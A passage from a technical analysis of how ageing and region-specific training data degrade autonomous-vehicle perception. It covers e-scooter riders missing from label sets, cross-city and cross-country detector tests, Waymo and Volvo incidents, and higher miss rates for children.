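An old recording can match a new car's cameras exactly and still show a street that has since changed. Converting the image cannot add an e-scooter that was not yet on the road. Abrecht and colleagues attribute such shifts to seasons, ageing sensors, fashion and new technologies, which act on different time scales. Seasonal change reverses every year, so images from last summer may suit this summer better than images from last winter. Ageing sensors change the image but not the street, which leaves lasting changes in traffic, in its rules and in the way people label it.

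### Four kinds of ageing

New kinds of object sometimes appear, such as rental e-scooters, delivery robots on the pavement and driverless vans without a windscreen. The labels for everything else in older images are still correct.

Known objects can also change in appearance. Carmakers redesign headlamps, people dress differently and cities resurface junctions. The correct label stays the same, so this is covariate shift. A model performs worse only if it relied on the details that changed.

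A third kind of ageing, a form of label shift, occurs when objects become more or less common on the road. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) cites a market forecast that shared e-scooters may account for 8 to 15% of all trips shorter than five miles.

The correct label for an image can also change. In September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on most street-lit roads from 30 to 20 mph, so an older image of such a street without speed signs should now be labelled 20 instead of 30. Label definitions change too. In instructions from the labelling company Scale AI, the class "pedestrian with object" includes people on scooters, while a separate class, "wheeled pedestrian", covers those on non-motorised scooters. A newer dataset, *Mixed Signals* (2025), has a class for small personal vehicles that includes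 electric scooters. If engineers merge datasets without reconciling these definitions, they will train the model on different labels for the same kind of rider.

### E-scooter riders without a class of their own

Annotators can only choose from the classes they are given. The camera labels in Waymo's public dataset cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so annotators must label an e-scooter rider as one of these or leave the rider unlabelled. The nuScenes dataset has a class for people on small personal vehicles, but its data card, a summary of the dataset's contents, lists only 395 boxes in that class, compared with 208,240 for adult pedestrians. There are fewer riders than boxes, since the same person usually appears in several frames.

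Most detectors are not trained on these few labels. In the supplement to *nuScenes*, Caesar and colleagues (2020) explain that they merged similar classes for the detection task and removed those with fewer than 10,000 boxes, which left ten of the original 23 classes. The removed classes included people on personal vehicles and wheelchair users.

That choice affects what the detector learns. If annotators label riders as pedestrians, it learns to report them as pedestrians. If they leave riders unlabelled, training usually treats the area as background and penalises the detector for finding anyone there. With only a few such riders among hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, the penalty has little effect. The detector will probably still report a pedestrian, because a standing rider looks much like one.

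In *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) tested the detector YOLOv3 on images from six cameras on a car. YOLOv3 had been trained on COCO, a general image collection from 2014 with a class for "person" but none for e-scooter riders. The 276 test images contained 171 riders and 985 pedestrians. YOLOv3 detected 140 of the riders (82%), labelling them all as persons, but only 63% of the pedestrians. Riders were therefore no harder to detect than pedestrians in this test, though they may have been closer to the car because the researchers chose scenes in which the car and scooter met.

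Apurv and colleagues then added a second network, trained on about 9,500 image sections with riders and as many without. It examined the area around each detected person, extended mainly to the sides and downwards to include the scooter. It recognised 127 of the 140 riders and took the other 13 for pedestrians. Overall, the system identified 74% of the riders correctly, and most of the remaining errors occurred because YOLOv3 had not found the rider at all.

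This remedy works less well in dense traffic, because a parked car easily hides something as low as a scooter. Gilroy and colleagues tested the same method on 1,130 images of riders and other road users, hidden to varying degrees, and its accuracy was only 0.439. They raised this to 0.599 by extending the search area downward when a person's bounding box was unusually short for its width, a sign that something hid the legs. They had pasted many of the obstacles into the images, so the scores may differ in real traffic, but a method that depends on seeing the scooter will have this weakness there too.

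Detectors do much better when they are trained with a separate class for e-scooter riders. For *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) collected 8,706 images in Gothenburg over a full year and labelled 5,091 e-scooter riders. On test scenes from the same city, two current detectors reached average precisions of 0.865 and 0.889 for riders, higher than for any of the other four classes. For riders who appeared small in the image, the scores were 0.574 and 0.499. Rasch and Pai recorded from scooters and bicycles and on foot, mostly by day in good weather, so detectors might score lower on images from a car's camera. Still, the results suggest that the main obstacle is the missing label rather than the rider's appearance. None of these studies compared a driving model trained before e-scooters became common with an updated one on the same streets, which would measure the effect of ageing directly.

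### From a wrong class to a wrong speed

A car has to predict where other road users will be in the next few seconds, and prediction models often use each road user's class. In Waymo's public motion data, for example, every track belongs to a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 m/s and moving bicycles average 4 m/s, according to Caesar and colleagues. Gilroy and colleagues report that e-scooters can reach 45 km/h (12.5 m/s).

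Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 23 m from a crossing, exactly the distance it needs to stop with the braking values used earlier. Without braking, it will reach the crossing in 1.7 s. A rider 8 m to the side of the car's lane is heading for the same crossing at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s). If the car treats the rider as a pedestrian moving at average walking speed, it calculates that the rider will enter the lane after 6.2 s, long after the car has passed, so it does not brake. The rider actually enters the lane after 1.4 s and is more than a metre into it when the car arrives.

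The car may detect the error in time, because it can measure speed by tracking an object over several frames. In the nuScenes results, a lidar-based detector estimated pedestrians' speeds with an average error of only 0.25 m/s. The wrong class is therefore most dangerous when the car has had little time to measure speed, as when a rider comes out from behind a van. Even when the measured speed is correct, the wrong class can lead to a wrong prediction, for example that the person will stop at the kerb. Gilroy and colleagues warn that the opposite mistake, classifying a pedestrian as a rider, could trigger unnecessary emergency braking and a collision from behind.

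### One junction in 2019–2020 and in 2023

To measure the overall effect of ageing, including changes other than new objects, engineers need images of the same place from different years, preferably from the same viewpoint. In *Constellation Dataset*, Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024) used a camera high on a building beside a Manhattan junction to record it in 2019–2020 and again in 2023. They converted the images to a view from directly above and labelled pedestrians and vehicles.

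They trained one YOLOv8x detector on the older images and another on the newer ones, then tested each on images from both periods. The table gives the average precision for each class and the mean across classes.

| Training images | Test images | Pedestrians | Vehicles | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 2019–2020 | 74.4 | 99.0 | 86.7 |
| 2019–2020 | 2023 | 77.8 | 93.5 | 85.6 |
| 2019–2020 | both | 76.7 | 95.8 | 86.3 |
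| 2023 | 2019–2020 | 59.7 | 97.2 | 78.5 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 88.1 | 97.5 | 92.8 |
| 2023 | both | 82.3 | 97.2 | 89.7 |

An engineer who tracked only the older model would see almost no ageing. Its mAP fell by 1.1 points between the two periods and its pedestrian score rose, but pedestrians were also easier to detect in the 2023 images. On those images, the model trained on 2023 data scored 7.2 points higher in mAP than the older model and 10.3 points higher for pedestrians. The mismatch also lowered the 2023 model's scores on the older images, where it scored 14.7 points below the older model for pedestrians.

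The recording method changed too, so not all of this can be attributed to changes in the street. The older images come from short videos with ten frames per second, whereas in 2023 the researchers kept one frame every 20 seconds. The older training set is larger, with 6,160 images against 4,070, but it covers only about ten minutes of traffic, while the newer one covers almost 23 hours. Frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the older model was trained on far fewer different pedestrians. This alone could explain much of its lower score on the 2023 images.

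Lack of variety cannot explain the loss in the other direction, because the 2023 model had the more varied training set. But the older test set has only 1,201 images from three recordings, or about two minutes of traffic, so unusual light in one recording could strongly affect the score.

The weather also differed. The complete test set includes 600 images from a day with wildfire smoke, and neither model had trained on smoke. These images must come from 2023, because none of the older videos has that many frames, and they make up almost a third of that year's test set. The city also resurfaced the junction, but five of the six test recordings from 2023 predate the work, so the new surface can't have had much effect.

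Turkcan and colleagues report no change of camera. They give no breakdown by month, so the seasons may differ between the periods, and the older images may include the quiet streets of the 2020 lockdown. They sensibly recommend collecting new data regularly, but the experiment does not establish how many points were lost to three years of ageing.

### What a century of portraits can show

Some datasets outside traffic cover much longer periods. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, July 2026) compared types of neural network on 37,921 portraits from American school yearbooks, taken between 1905 and 2013. The networks classified each person as male or female from a 32 × 32 pixel image. The researchers trained each network on all portraits up to a certain year, then tested it on portraits from that period and from later ones.

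Convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining small local patterns and are common in perception models, were the most accurate within the training period. The best reached about 93% in that period but averaged about 79% on later years. Among the simple networks not designed around image structure, the smallest lost just 7 points, from 69% to 62%. The researchers also used large networks that other developers had trained on general images, and replaced only the final layer. These networks lost 8 to 10 points.

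Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the convolutional networks rely on fine details that separate the classes well in one period but soon go out of date. Maps of the pixels that influenced the decision support this, since one convolutional network relied mainly on the eyes and the simple network used the whole picture. A detector that recognises cars mainly by the shape of their headlamps could have the same weakness. But the network whose accuracy fell most was still much more accurate on later portraits than the one whose accuracy fell least, so a small drop is not a sufficient reason to choose a model.

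The percentages are weak evidence about roads. A driving dataset is more likely to be five or ten years old than fifty, a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them, and buses change less over time than hairstyles do. The portraits also come from *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark that includes only datasets on which performance dropped substantially over time. Even so, most types of network in the study lost only about 3 points when assigning scientific abstracts to subjects. The study gives manufacturers a reason to test candidate models on images from after the training period, but they cannot use it to estimate how quickly their own data ages.

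### Measuring how fast a dataset ages

A manufacturer with several years of recordings can measure this itself. The test has to separate two causes of a falling score, because newer images may simply be harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, found signs of this in the yearbook portraits. In the features they extracted, male and female portraits were well apart around 1960 and overlapped more in later decades. They therefore divide the older model's score by that of a model trained on the same period as the test images:

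g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here *A*(*t*, *τ*) is the accuracy of a model trained on period *t* and tested on period *τ*. A value of 1 means the older training data is as good as current data, and 0.9 means the model has lost a tenth of the achievable accuracy.

Applied to road data, the test has five steps:

1. Divide the recordings into periods, using only those from the same camera set-up and region.
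2. Draw equally large training sets from each period, with the same mix of months, times of day, weather and types of road.
3. Label all of them according to the same definitions.
4. Train the same model on each period several times, so that random variation between training runs becomes visible.
5. Test every version on unused drives from its own period and each later one, calculate *g*, and compare the results by the time gap.

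Constellation shows that the size of a training set should be measured by the number of separate drives as well as the number of images. Keeping that size fixed also matters, because the cumulative training used by Holzinger and Colletti gives later models more data. Cumulative training is realistic, but it does not separate the benefit of newer images from the benefit of more images.

The following scores are invented to show the calculation. They represent average precision for pedestrians.

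| Training year | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80 | 74 | 66 | 63 |
| 2022 | | 78 | 71 | 67 |
| 2024 | | | 74 | 71 |
| 2026 | | | | 75 |

In this invented example, the 2020 model scores 14 points lower on the 2024 test than on the 2020 test. A model trained on 2024 images scores 74 on the 2024 test, so 6 of the 14 points come from harder images and 8 from older training data. The ratio *g* is 66/74, or 0.89. Averaged over all pairs of training and test years with the same gap, it is 0.95 after two years, 0.89 after four and 0.84 after six. If the manufacturer requires a ratio of at least 0.9, it needs new training data before four years have passed.

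Iovine and colleagues define the stability horizon as the longest gap at which *g* still meets the limit. For one model trained on satellite images, it averaged 5.1 years, but their limit of 0.6 allowed the model to lose 40% of the achievable accuracy. Their definition also allows *g* to fall below the limit and recover later. For a car, it would be safer to count only the time until *g* first falls below the limit.

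Engineers should derive the limit from the safety requirements and calculate *g* separately for each class and distance. E-scooter riders are so few that a model could miss half of them while the ratio for all road users stayed above 0.95.

### Cut-off dates and checks by content

The simplest response to ageing is to exclude all data older than a fixed date. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, October 2026), a paper on planning datasets for trucks and trams, considers only urban road datasets published in 2020 or later because earlier ones "may contain outdated information". It uses the date to narrow a comparison of datasets and does not propose it as a rule for training. Such a rule would be easy to apply and check, but a dataset's publication date can differ from its recording date. For example, the paper includes nuScenes as a 2020 dataset, although the *nuScenes* paper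 first appeared in March 2019, so the images are older than the cut-off.

Age is also a poor measure of whether an image is still useful. A pedestrian crossing a wet street in 2016 looks much like one today, and rare events take years to collect. If a fleet records ten wheelchair users at dusk each year, a manufacturer that keeps only the last three years of a ten-year archive has 30 examples instead of 100. Constellation offers some support for keeping old images. YOLOv8x scored 93.0 on the complete test set when trained on images from both periods, compared with 89.7 for the 2023 images alone and 86.3 for the older ones alone. Part of the gain may come from the older images in the test set, and Constellation reports no separate score for the combined model on 2023 images.

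The objection is largely right for training data, but it applies differently to the four kinds of ageing. When new objects have appeared or known ones look different, the old examples are still correct and the manufacturer only has to add recent ones. When frequencies have changed, it can give common objects more weight in training. Training on old labels produces wrong answers only when a rule or definition has changed, or when annotators left a new object unlabelled. Even then, correcting the labels is often enough. A manufacturer could run a detector like Rasch and Pai's over its archive and have people check every "pedestrian" it identifies as an e-scooter rider. Rasch and Pai similarly compared a model's output with the existing labels to find errors in their own dataset.

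Kroth and colleagues check what a dataset's images contain by looking up the recorded GPS positions in OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain. They found four roundabouts along the nuScenes routes and 33 accessible to trucks within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt, their target area. If a city has replaced a junction with a roundabout since the recording, a count based on today's map would include a roundabout that none of the images show. Comparing the map from the recording date with the current one would be a test for ageing, although volunteers may enter a change late or not at all.

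Another option is to compare the images statistically. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A network first turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. With *a* and *a′* as features of old images, *b* and *b′* as features of recent ones, and *k* as a measure of similarity, the calculation is

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

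MMD is close to zero if old and recent images are about as similar to each other as the images within each set are. The study used MMD to compare generated images with real ones while investigating the difference between day and night, so its usefulness for detecting ageing is untested. A different season could produce a large value without any lasting change. A few e-scooters in thousands of images would hardly affect the value, and a new speed limit on an unchanged street would not affect it at all.

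Reis and colleagues propose selecting recordings by relevance, balance, diversity and similarity to what the dataset already contains. A manufacturer could apply the same criteria to old images, keeping rare scenes, such as a wheelchair user at dusk, and removing repetitive ones, such as empty motorways. But they leave the comparison of specific measures to future work, so there is no established threshold for keeping an image.

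A date limit makes more sense for the images used in the final test, because an old test set with no e-scooters cannot show that a model mistakes e-scooter riders for pedestrians. Old recordings of rare events can remain in a separate test, as long as a high score there does not make up for failures on current streets.

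## Images from a single region

Training data can come from the wrong country even when the camera and the year are right. Kroth and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 of 191 driving datasets came from Europe, half of those from Germany, and 40 came from the United States. A manufacturer that trains on such data and sells the car in Australia or Brazil has few labelled examples of what the car will encounter there. A dataset from a single city can also be biased, for example if it contains many adults and few children.

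### What changes from one region to another

Watanabe and Wolf (2018) point out in *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment* that clothing, car designs, animals and architecture differ between cities. They conclude that it is safer to create a dataset for each region in which a vehicle will drive. A regional difference is dangerous only if it makes some output of the perception model wrong, and which output is at risk depends on the difference.

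| Regional difference | Example | Output most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle size | Pickups over 5 m long in the United States, compact cars of about 4 m in Germany | Size of the box, sometimes distance |
| Vehicle type | Auto-rickshaws in India | Class, and through it the predicted path |
| Signs | Yellow diamonds as warning signs in the United States, red-bordered triangles in most of Europe | Class of the sign |
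| Signals | Traffic lights beyond the junction in the United States, before it in Germany | Which light applies to the car |
| Lane markings | A yellow line between opposing directions in the United States, yellow lines for temporary lanes in German roadworks | Position and direction of lanes |
| Driving side | Left in Singapore, right in Boston | Direction of lanes and of other vehicles |
| Animals | Kangaroos in Australia | Missed animal or wrong distance |
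| Clothing | Long robes that hide the legs | Missed pedestrian |
| Street layout | Tram tracks and cycle lanes | Free space |

Most of these differences are covariate or label shift, so the old labels remain correct and the manufacturer only has to add local examples. Yellow lane markings are a case of concept shift. A model trained in the United States has learned that traffic beyond the yellow line is oncoming, but in German roadworks yellow lines replace the white ones and can separate lanes going in the same direction. Adding German images without giving the model the country as an input would make the training examples contradictory.

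Engineers can mirror images to imitate driving on the other side of the road. Mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs, so the mirrored images suit a vehicle detector better than a sign detector.

Some regional errors arise outside perception. A round sign with a red border and the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph (about 80 km/h) in Britain. If a car reads the number correctly but applies the wrong unit, training it on more images of the sign will not correct the error. A report that a car broke a traffic rule in a new country is therefore weak evidence of a gap in its perception data.

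### A detector trained in Germany and tested in the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, compared five public datasets and attributed most of the accuracy lost between regions to differences in car size. KITTI was recorded in Karlsruhe and the surrounding countryside, in clear weather and by day. Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo come from American cities, and nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore. The two detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, use lidar scans and no camera images, so differences in colour and daylight do not affect the results.

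The main score was average precision for cars, which required the same strict 70% overlap between 3D boxes as the CHARM3R tests. On unobstructed cars within 30 m in the Waymo data, PointRCNN scored 85.3 when trained on Waymo and 11.9 when trained on KITTI. On the KITTI data, it scored 82.5 when trained on KITTI and 13.1 when trained on Waymo.

The detectors had still found most of the cars and put boxes in roughly the right place, but the boxes were the wrong size. When Wang and colleagues lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes below 40% on KITTI, the models trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

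The average labelled car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high in KITTI, and 4.80 m long, 2.11 m wide and 1.79 m high in Waymo. The boxes have volumes of 9.6 and 18.1 m³, so even if the smaller one lies entirely inside the larger, the overlap is 9.6/18.1, or 0.53. A detector that predicts the average German size for an average American car therefore fails the test even when it places the box perfectly.

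The researchers tried several corrections. The table compares the scores of the detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo with those of the matching detector.

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI, unchanged | 11.9 |
| Size difference added to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Trained further on KITTI scenes with enlarged cars | 53.3 |
| Trained further on ten labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
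| True size substituted for each detected car | 77.1 |
| Trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

Adding the average difference to the output hardly helped because the detector had already made its boxes slightly larger in response to the larger shapes in the scans, so adding the full difference made them too large. The third method, statistical normalisation, changes the training data instead. For each car in KITTI, the researchers enlarged the labelled box by the difference between the two averages, stretched the lidar points inside it to fit, and put them back into the scene. They trained the detector further on these altered scenes, which recovered 56% of the loss without using any labelled scans from the United States.

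The averages can also come from car sales figures, which showed a similar difference between the two countries, 0.75 m in length and 0.26 m in height. The correction worked almost as well with these figures. A manufacturer could get them before its first test drive in a new market.

These datasets differ in their labels and lidars as well as their geography. Waymo puts trucks and buses in the same class as cars, which raises its average vehicle size. This can't explain the whole size difference, since the average car is also 4.5 to 4.7 m long in the three other datasets, which separate cars from larger vehicles. A detector trained on Lyft lost 21 points on Waymo although both datasets come from the United States, and the size correction helped less between American datasets.

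Data ageing may also explain some of the gap. KITTI dates from 2011, and in the later sales figures the average new car in Germany was 4.40 m long, half a metre longer than the average car in KITTI. New cars are only some of the cars on the road, but a German dataset from 2019 would probably have transferred better.

Misjudging a vehicle's size is less dangerous than missing the vehicle, but it can still make a gap look free when it is not. A sensor records only the near side of a vehicle, so the detector has to infer where the far side is. An error of 0.9 m in length can therefore matter when the automated vehicle drives around a parked pickup or turns behind a crossing one. In camera-based models, a wrong size can also distort the distance estimate. If a model has learned the average Waymo height and estimates distance from apparent size alone, it would estimate 23 m for a car of average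 KITTI height that is 20 m away. The networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested relied mainly on position in the image, so their error would be smaller. Pedestrians differ less in size between these datasets, and Wang and colleagues expect less benefit from correcting for the difference.

### Newer tests between cities

A test that uses the same cameras in different regions can separate the effect of the region from that of the hardware. The nuScenes recordings allow this because cars of the same model, with the same sensor layout, drove in both Singapore and Boston. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models only on the Singapore scenes and tested them in Boston, where the buildings, plants and driving side are different. For comparison, they trained the same models on both cities.

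| Task | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mAP) | 16.45 | 10.18 |
| Map of the surroundings (overlap, %) | 76.01 | 43.47 |
| Planned path, distance from the driver's path | 0.87 m | 1.05 m |
| Planned paths with a collision | 0.37% | 0.44% |

The loss was largest for the map, which depends directly on the street layout. Collision rates changed little, and they are weak evidence when the car never carries out its plan.

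Two other differences probably enlarge the gap. The training set for both cities was more than twice as large (28,130 samples against 12,435), and it is unclear from the description of the comparison whether the model trained on both cities had already learned from some of the test streets. The amount of data alone is unlikely to explain the result. When Qian and colleagues halved the labelled data for their improved method, it lost only 0.6 points in detection and 2.1 in mapping, although it also learned from generated images. The scores in the comparison were also low. The detector, StreamPETR, scored above 40 on nuScenes in its developers' own tests, so the losses may differ in size for a well-trained model.

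The improved method, CityGen, gives Singapore scenes the appearance of Boston. A model that links images to language describes unlabelled Boston images, and a video generator creates new images from these descriptions. The lanes and labelled boxes of the Singapore scenes determine the layout of the new images, so the old labels still apply. Training first on these images and then on the real Singapore ones raised the detection score from 10.18 to 13.06 and the mapping score from 43.47 to 50.84. This recovered almost half of the loss in detection but less than a quarter of the loss in mapping. The generated streets keep Singapore's layout, including traffic on the left, which may be why mapping recovered less of its loss.

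Part of the gain came from having more images, not from their looking like Boston. When the images were generated from descriptions of Singapore instead, the detection score was still 11.24. Earlier video generators gave mixed results, and two of them made detection slightly worse than using no generated images.

Other recent tests cover more places, but they also change the cameras. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) is a benchmark for detectors that use video from one camera. A detector is trained on one of four datasets (Waymo, nuScenes, Lyft or the Chinese dataset ONCE), and its score is the average over the other three. The datasets differ considerably in their lenses, camera mounting heights and the positions of labelled objects around the car. A low score could therefore come from the different camera setup or from the region, so a manufacturer could not use it to decide whether to convert its images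 or record new ones.

Roadside traffic cameras have the same problem. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (2026) describes a competition in which teams submitted detectors for a city whose images they never received. The winner reached an mAP of 47.53, but this score alone does not show how much the change of region reduced accuracy. Measuring that would require a matching result from a detector trained in the test city, and camera viewpoints changed along with road layouts and vehicles.

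### Kangaroos, bus lanes and closed freeways

Volvo's trouble with kangaroos is the clearest case from a carmaker, because the company explained the error. Volvo developed its detection of large animals in Sweden, where the main danger is moose, and later tested it in a nature reserve near Canberra. In 2017 David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that a kangaroo appeared further away in mid-jump and closer when it landed, because the system used the ground as its reference for distance.

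The ground-contact formula produces this error. With a camera 1.6 m above the road, the formula gives a distance of 29 m for a kangaroo that is 20 m away and half a metre off the ground. Lowering the camera by half a metre would cause the same error.

This perception error has a documented regional cause, but Pickett described that cause as an assumption about how animals move, which holds for moose and fails for kangaroos. More kangaroo images would help only if the system could learn to estimate distance in some other way. Volvo said it had found the problem during development and would solve it before selling driverless cars in Australia.

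Tesla's case is harder to interpret. In February 2025 the company released driver assistance for city streets in China, and owners soon posted videos of cars in bicycle and bus lanes, some of which led to fines. Tesla was known to be short of local data. Elon Musk said on an earnings call in January 2025 that China did not allow the company to take training video out of the country and that the American government did not allow it to train in China. Tesla instead used publicly available internet videos of Chinese roads and signs.

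The videos do not show what the perception model had detected, so they do not establish a connection between the two. On the same call, Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties in China because cars may use them only at certain hours. A car can enter such a lane because it failed to read the sign, because it read the sign but applied the wrong hours, or because its planner chose the lane anyway. Only the first is a perception error, and no public information shows how often each occurred.

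Driverless taxis expanded quickly in 2026, and reports of new errors increased at the same time. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and its cars kept meeting situations they could not handle. This is weak evidence for a regional cause, because a fleet that drives three times as far with the same error rate produces three times as many incidents. Showing that the new cities are responsible would require comparing errors per kilometre in new and old cities, on similar roads.

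The recalls of November 2026 illustrate the difficulty. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an official description of the freeway fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both perception (recognizing) and planning (avoiding).

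At least eight such incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The incidents involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's sensors, so a single change of cameras is unlikely to explain them. A new city is not an obvious explanation either, because in May a Waymo had already driven through a freeway construction zone with passengers from San Francisco, which was in Waymo's public dataset by 2019. Closed lanes are temporary and rare everywhere, so the training data may contain too few examples of them, but no published finding confirms this.

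The Chinese company Momenta and Uber opened a robotaxi trial in Munich to the public on November 18, 2026, with a safety officer in every car. Gasgoo's *Chinese Robotaxis Expand Overseas, Face Scrutiny from European Passengers* (2026) describes Chinese road data as a foundation for training, to which the system must still add local road elements and traffic rules, such as tram tracks, cycle lanes and right of way at junctions. Momenta began preparing in Europe in 2021, so the trial does not show that a system trained in China can start in Germany without local work. The article documents no perception errors, but a few weeks without a reported accident would reveal little about rare errors, because the cars drive in a limited area with a safety officer on board.

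### Children and other people who are rare in the data

A manufacturer can record in the right city and still collect too few examples of some groups of people. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested whether eight detectors miss some groups more often than others. They added labels for age, gender and skin tone to 8,311 images from four sets of street recordings, labelling only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label (about 3%) were children.

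In the revised version of the study, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the eight detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The gap was statistically significant for every detector. It was also large for the best detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, which missed 26.1% of children and 5.2% of adults.

The skin-tone result changed between the two versions. The first reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people by 7.5 percentage points, and that the difference grew from 7.1 points by day to 9.9 at night. In the revised version, the average difference is 0.4 points in the opposite direction and is not significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Both versions use the same number of labelled people, so the change must come from how the researchers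 ran or scored the detectors. The original title states the earlier result, so citing it as a finding means citing a result that the revised version replaced.

The table gives the average miss rates from the revised version.

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Light-skinned people | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 27.2% | 44.0% |
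| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |

Darkness raised the miss rate for every group by far more than it changed the differences between groups. The night-time samples are also small, with about 71 children and 119 dark-skinned people, judging from the percentages. With so few children, their miss rate is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way. The gap between children and adults is therefore well established, but the sample is too small to confirm its apparent growth at night from 22 to 25 points.

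The gap could come from size instead of rarity. Li and colleagues found that both children and missed pedestrians tend to have small bounding boxes in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall is 50 pixels high at 34 m, while a child 1.1 m tall is 50 pixels high at only 22 m. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 23 m to stop, so a detector that needs about 50 pixels finds the adult in time but the child a metre too late.

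The gap is just as dangerous under that explanation, because the car has to stop for the child at the same distance, but the remedy is different. Additional images of children are the remedy if children are too rare in the training data, but a camera with higher resolution may help more if the cause is their small size. Li and colleagues varied the number of adults in the test and the gap remained, but that result does not show whether the training data causes it. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare children and adults of equal height in pixels, and then retrain a detector with more images of children.

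*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, sorted by posture and by which parts of the body were hidden. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, held their arms straight or appeared from the side, as people crossing in front of the car usually do. Hidden legs had the largest effect. At a medium confidence threshold, the detector ALFNet's miss rate was about 32 points higher for people with a hidden left ankle than for people whose left ankle was visible. For a hidden nose, the difference was about 4 points.

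If children stand behind parked cars more often than adults, or adults walk while children wait at the kerb, a simple comparison by age will include these effects. The earlier study excluded people who were mostly hidden, which limits the first problem but not the second. Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their comparisons on pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall to see whether the differences depended on size, and the age result still needs a similar check.

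They did not test age or skin tone, but they cite an earlier finding that detectors overlooked children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults, compared with 1.8 times in the averages above. They also cite another finding that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in poor light. The studies agree that detectors miss children more often than adults, but they differ on the size of that gap and on the direction of the difference for skin tone.

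### How much local data a broadly trained model needs

Watanabe and Wolf made their demand for a dataset per region in 2018, when developers mostly trained each detector on one labelled dataset. Many now start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on huge, varied and mostly unlabelled data, and train it further for driving. Sathyam and Li (2025), who work at the robotaxi company Zoox, argue in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* that this general knowledge helps a model adapt to conditions missing from its driving data. They rate foundation models high and traditional models low on ability to generalise, but these ratings are judgements about types of model, not measurements of how well models transfer between countries. They also list failures on unfamiliar inputs among the remaining problems.

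The pedestrian study offers weak, indirect evidence that varied training data protects against regional bias. Its skin-tone labels exist only for BDD100k, a dataset from American cities, while two of the other three datasets are European daytime recordings. Four of the detectors are general ones, which developers normally train on the varied photographs of COCO. The other four are specialised pedestrian detectors, which developers usually train on CityPersons, a set of European street images. By day, the general detectors missed about 6% of the light-skinned people in BDD100k, compared with 8% of adults in all the daytime images. The specialised detectors missed 49%, compared with 29%. Only the specialised detectors did much worse on the American images. However, the two groups also differ in design, so the training data may not be the cause.

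Wayve, the British company behind the 100-hour figure for a new vehicle, has also published one of the few figures for how much data it took to adapt a driving model to a new country. Wayve says it adapted a model developed in Britain to American roads with 500 hours of local recordings, collected over eight weeks. The model had to learn to drive on the right and to handle junctions where every driver has a stop sign. The result is the company's own and covers driving as a whole, so it does not show how many pedestrians or signs the model missed before and after the additional training.

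Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on perception itself, although their detectors were far from foundation models. Training on ten labelled Waymo scenes closed about 80% of the gap between the detector trained in Germany and one trained on Waymo. On KITTI, detectors pretrained on Lyft or Waymo needed only 20 local scenes to match one trained from scratch on 500. Foreign data was therefore worth keeping, and the detectors had little to relearn for each region.

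These scores cover only cars, which appear in almost every scene. Ten or 20 scenes can teach a detector how long the local cars are, but they will rarely include a kangaroo or a child at dusk. Whether someone has looked for such cases matters more than how much local data they have recorded. Watanabe and Wolf also argue that test examples must represent the region of use, which applies equally to a model trained on data from fifty countries. Even if a manufacturer needs only a little Australian data to train its detector, it needs enough Australian test data to measure how often the detector misses kangaroos.

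## Checking for mismatch before a vehicle is released

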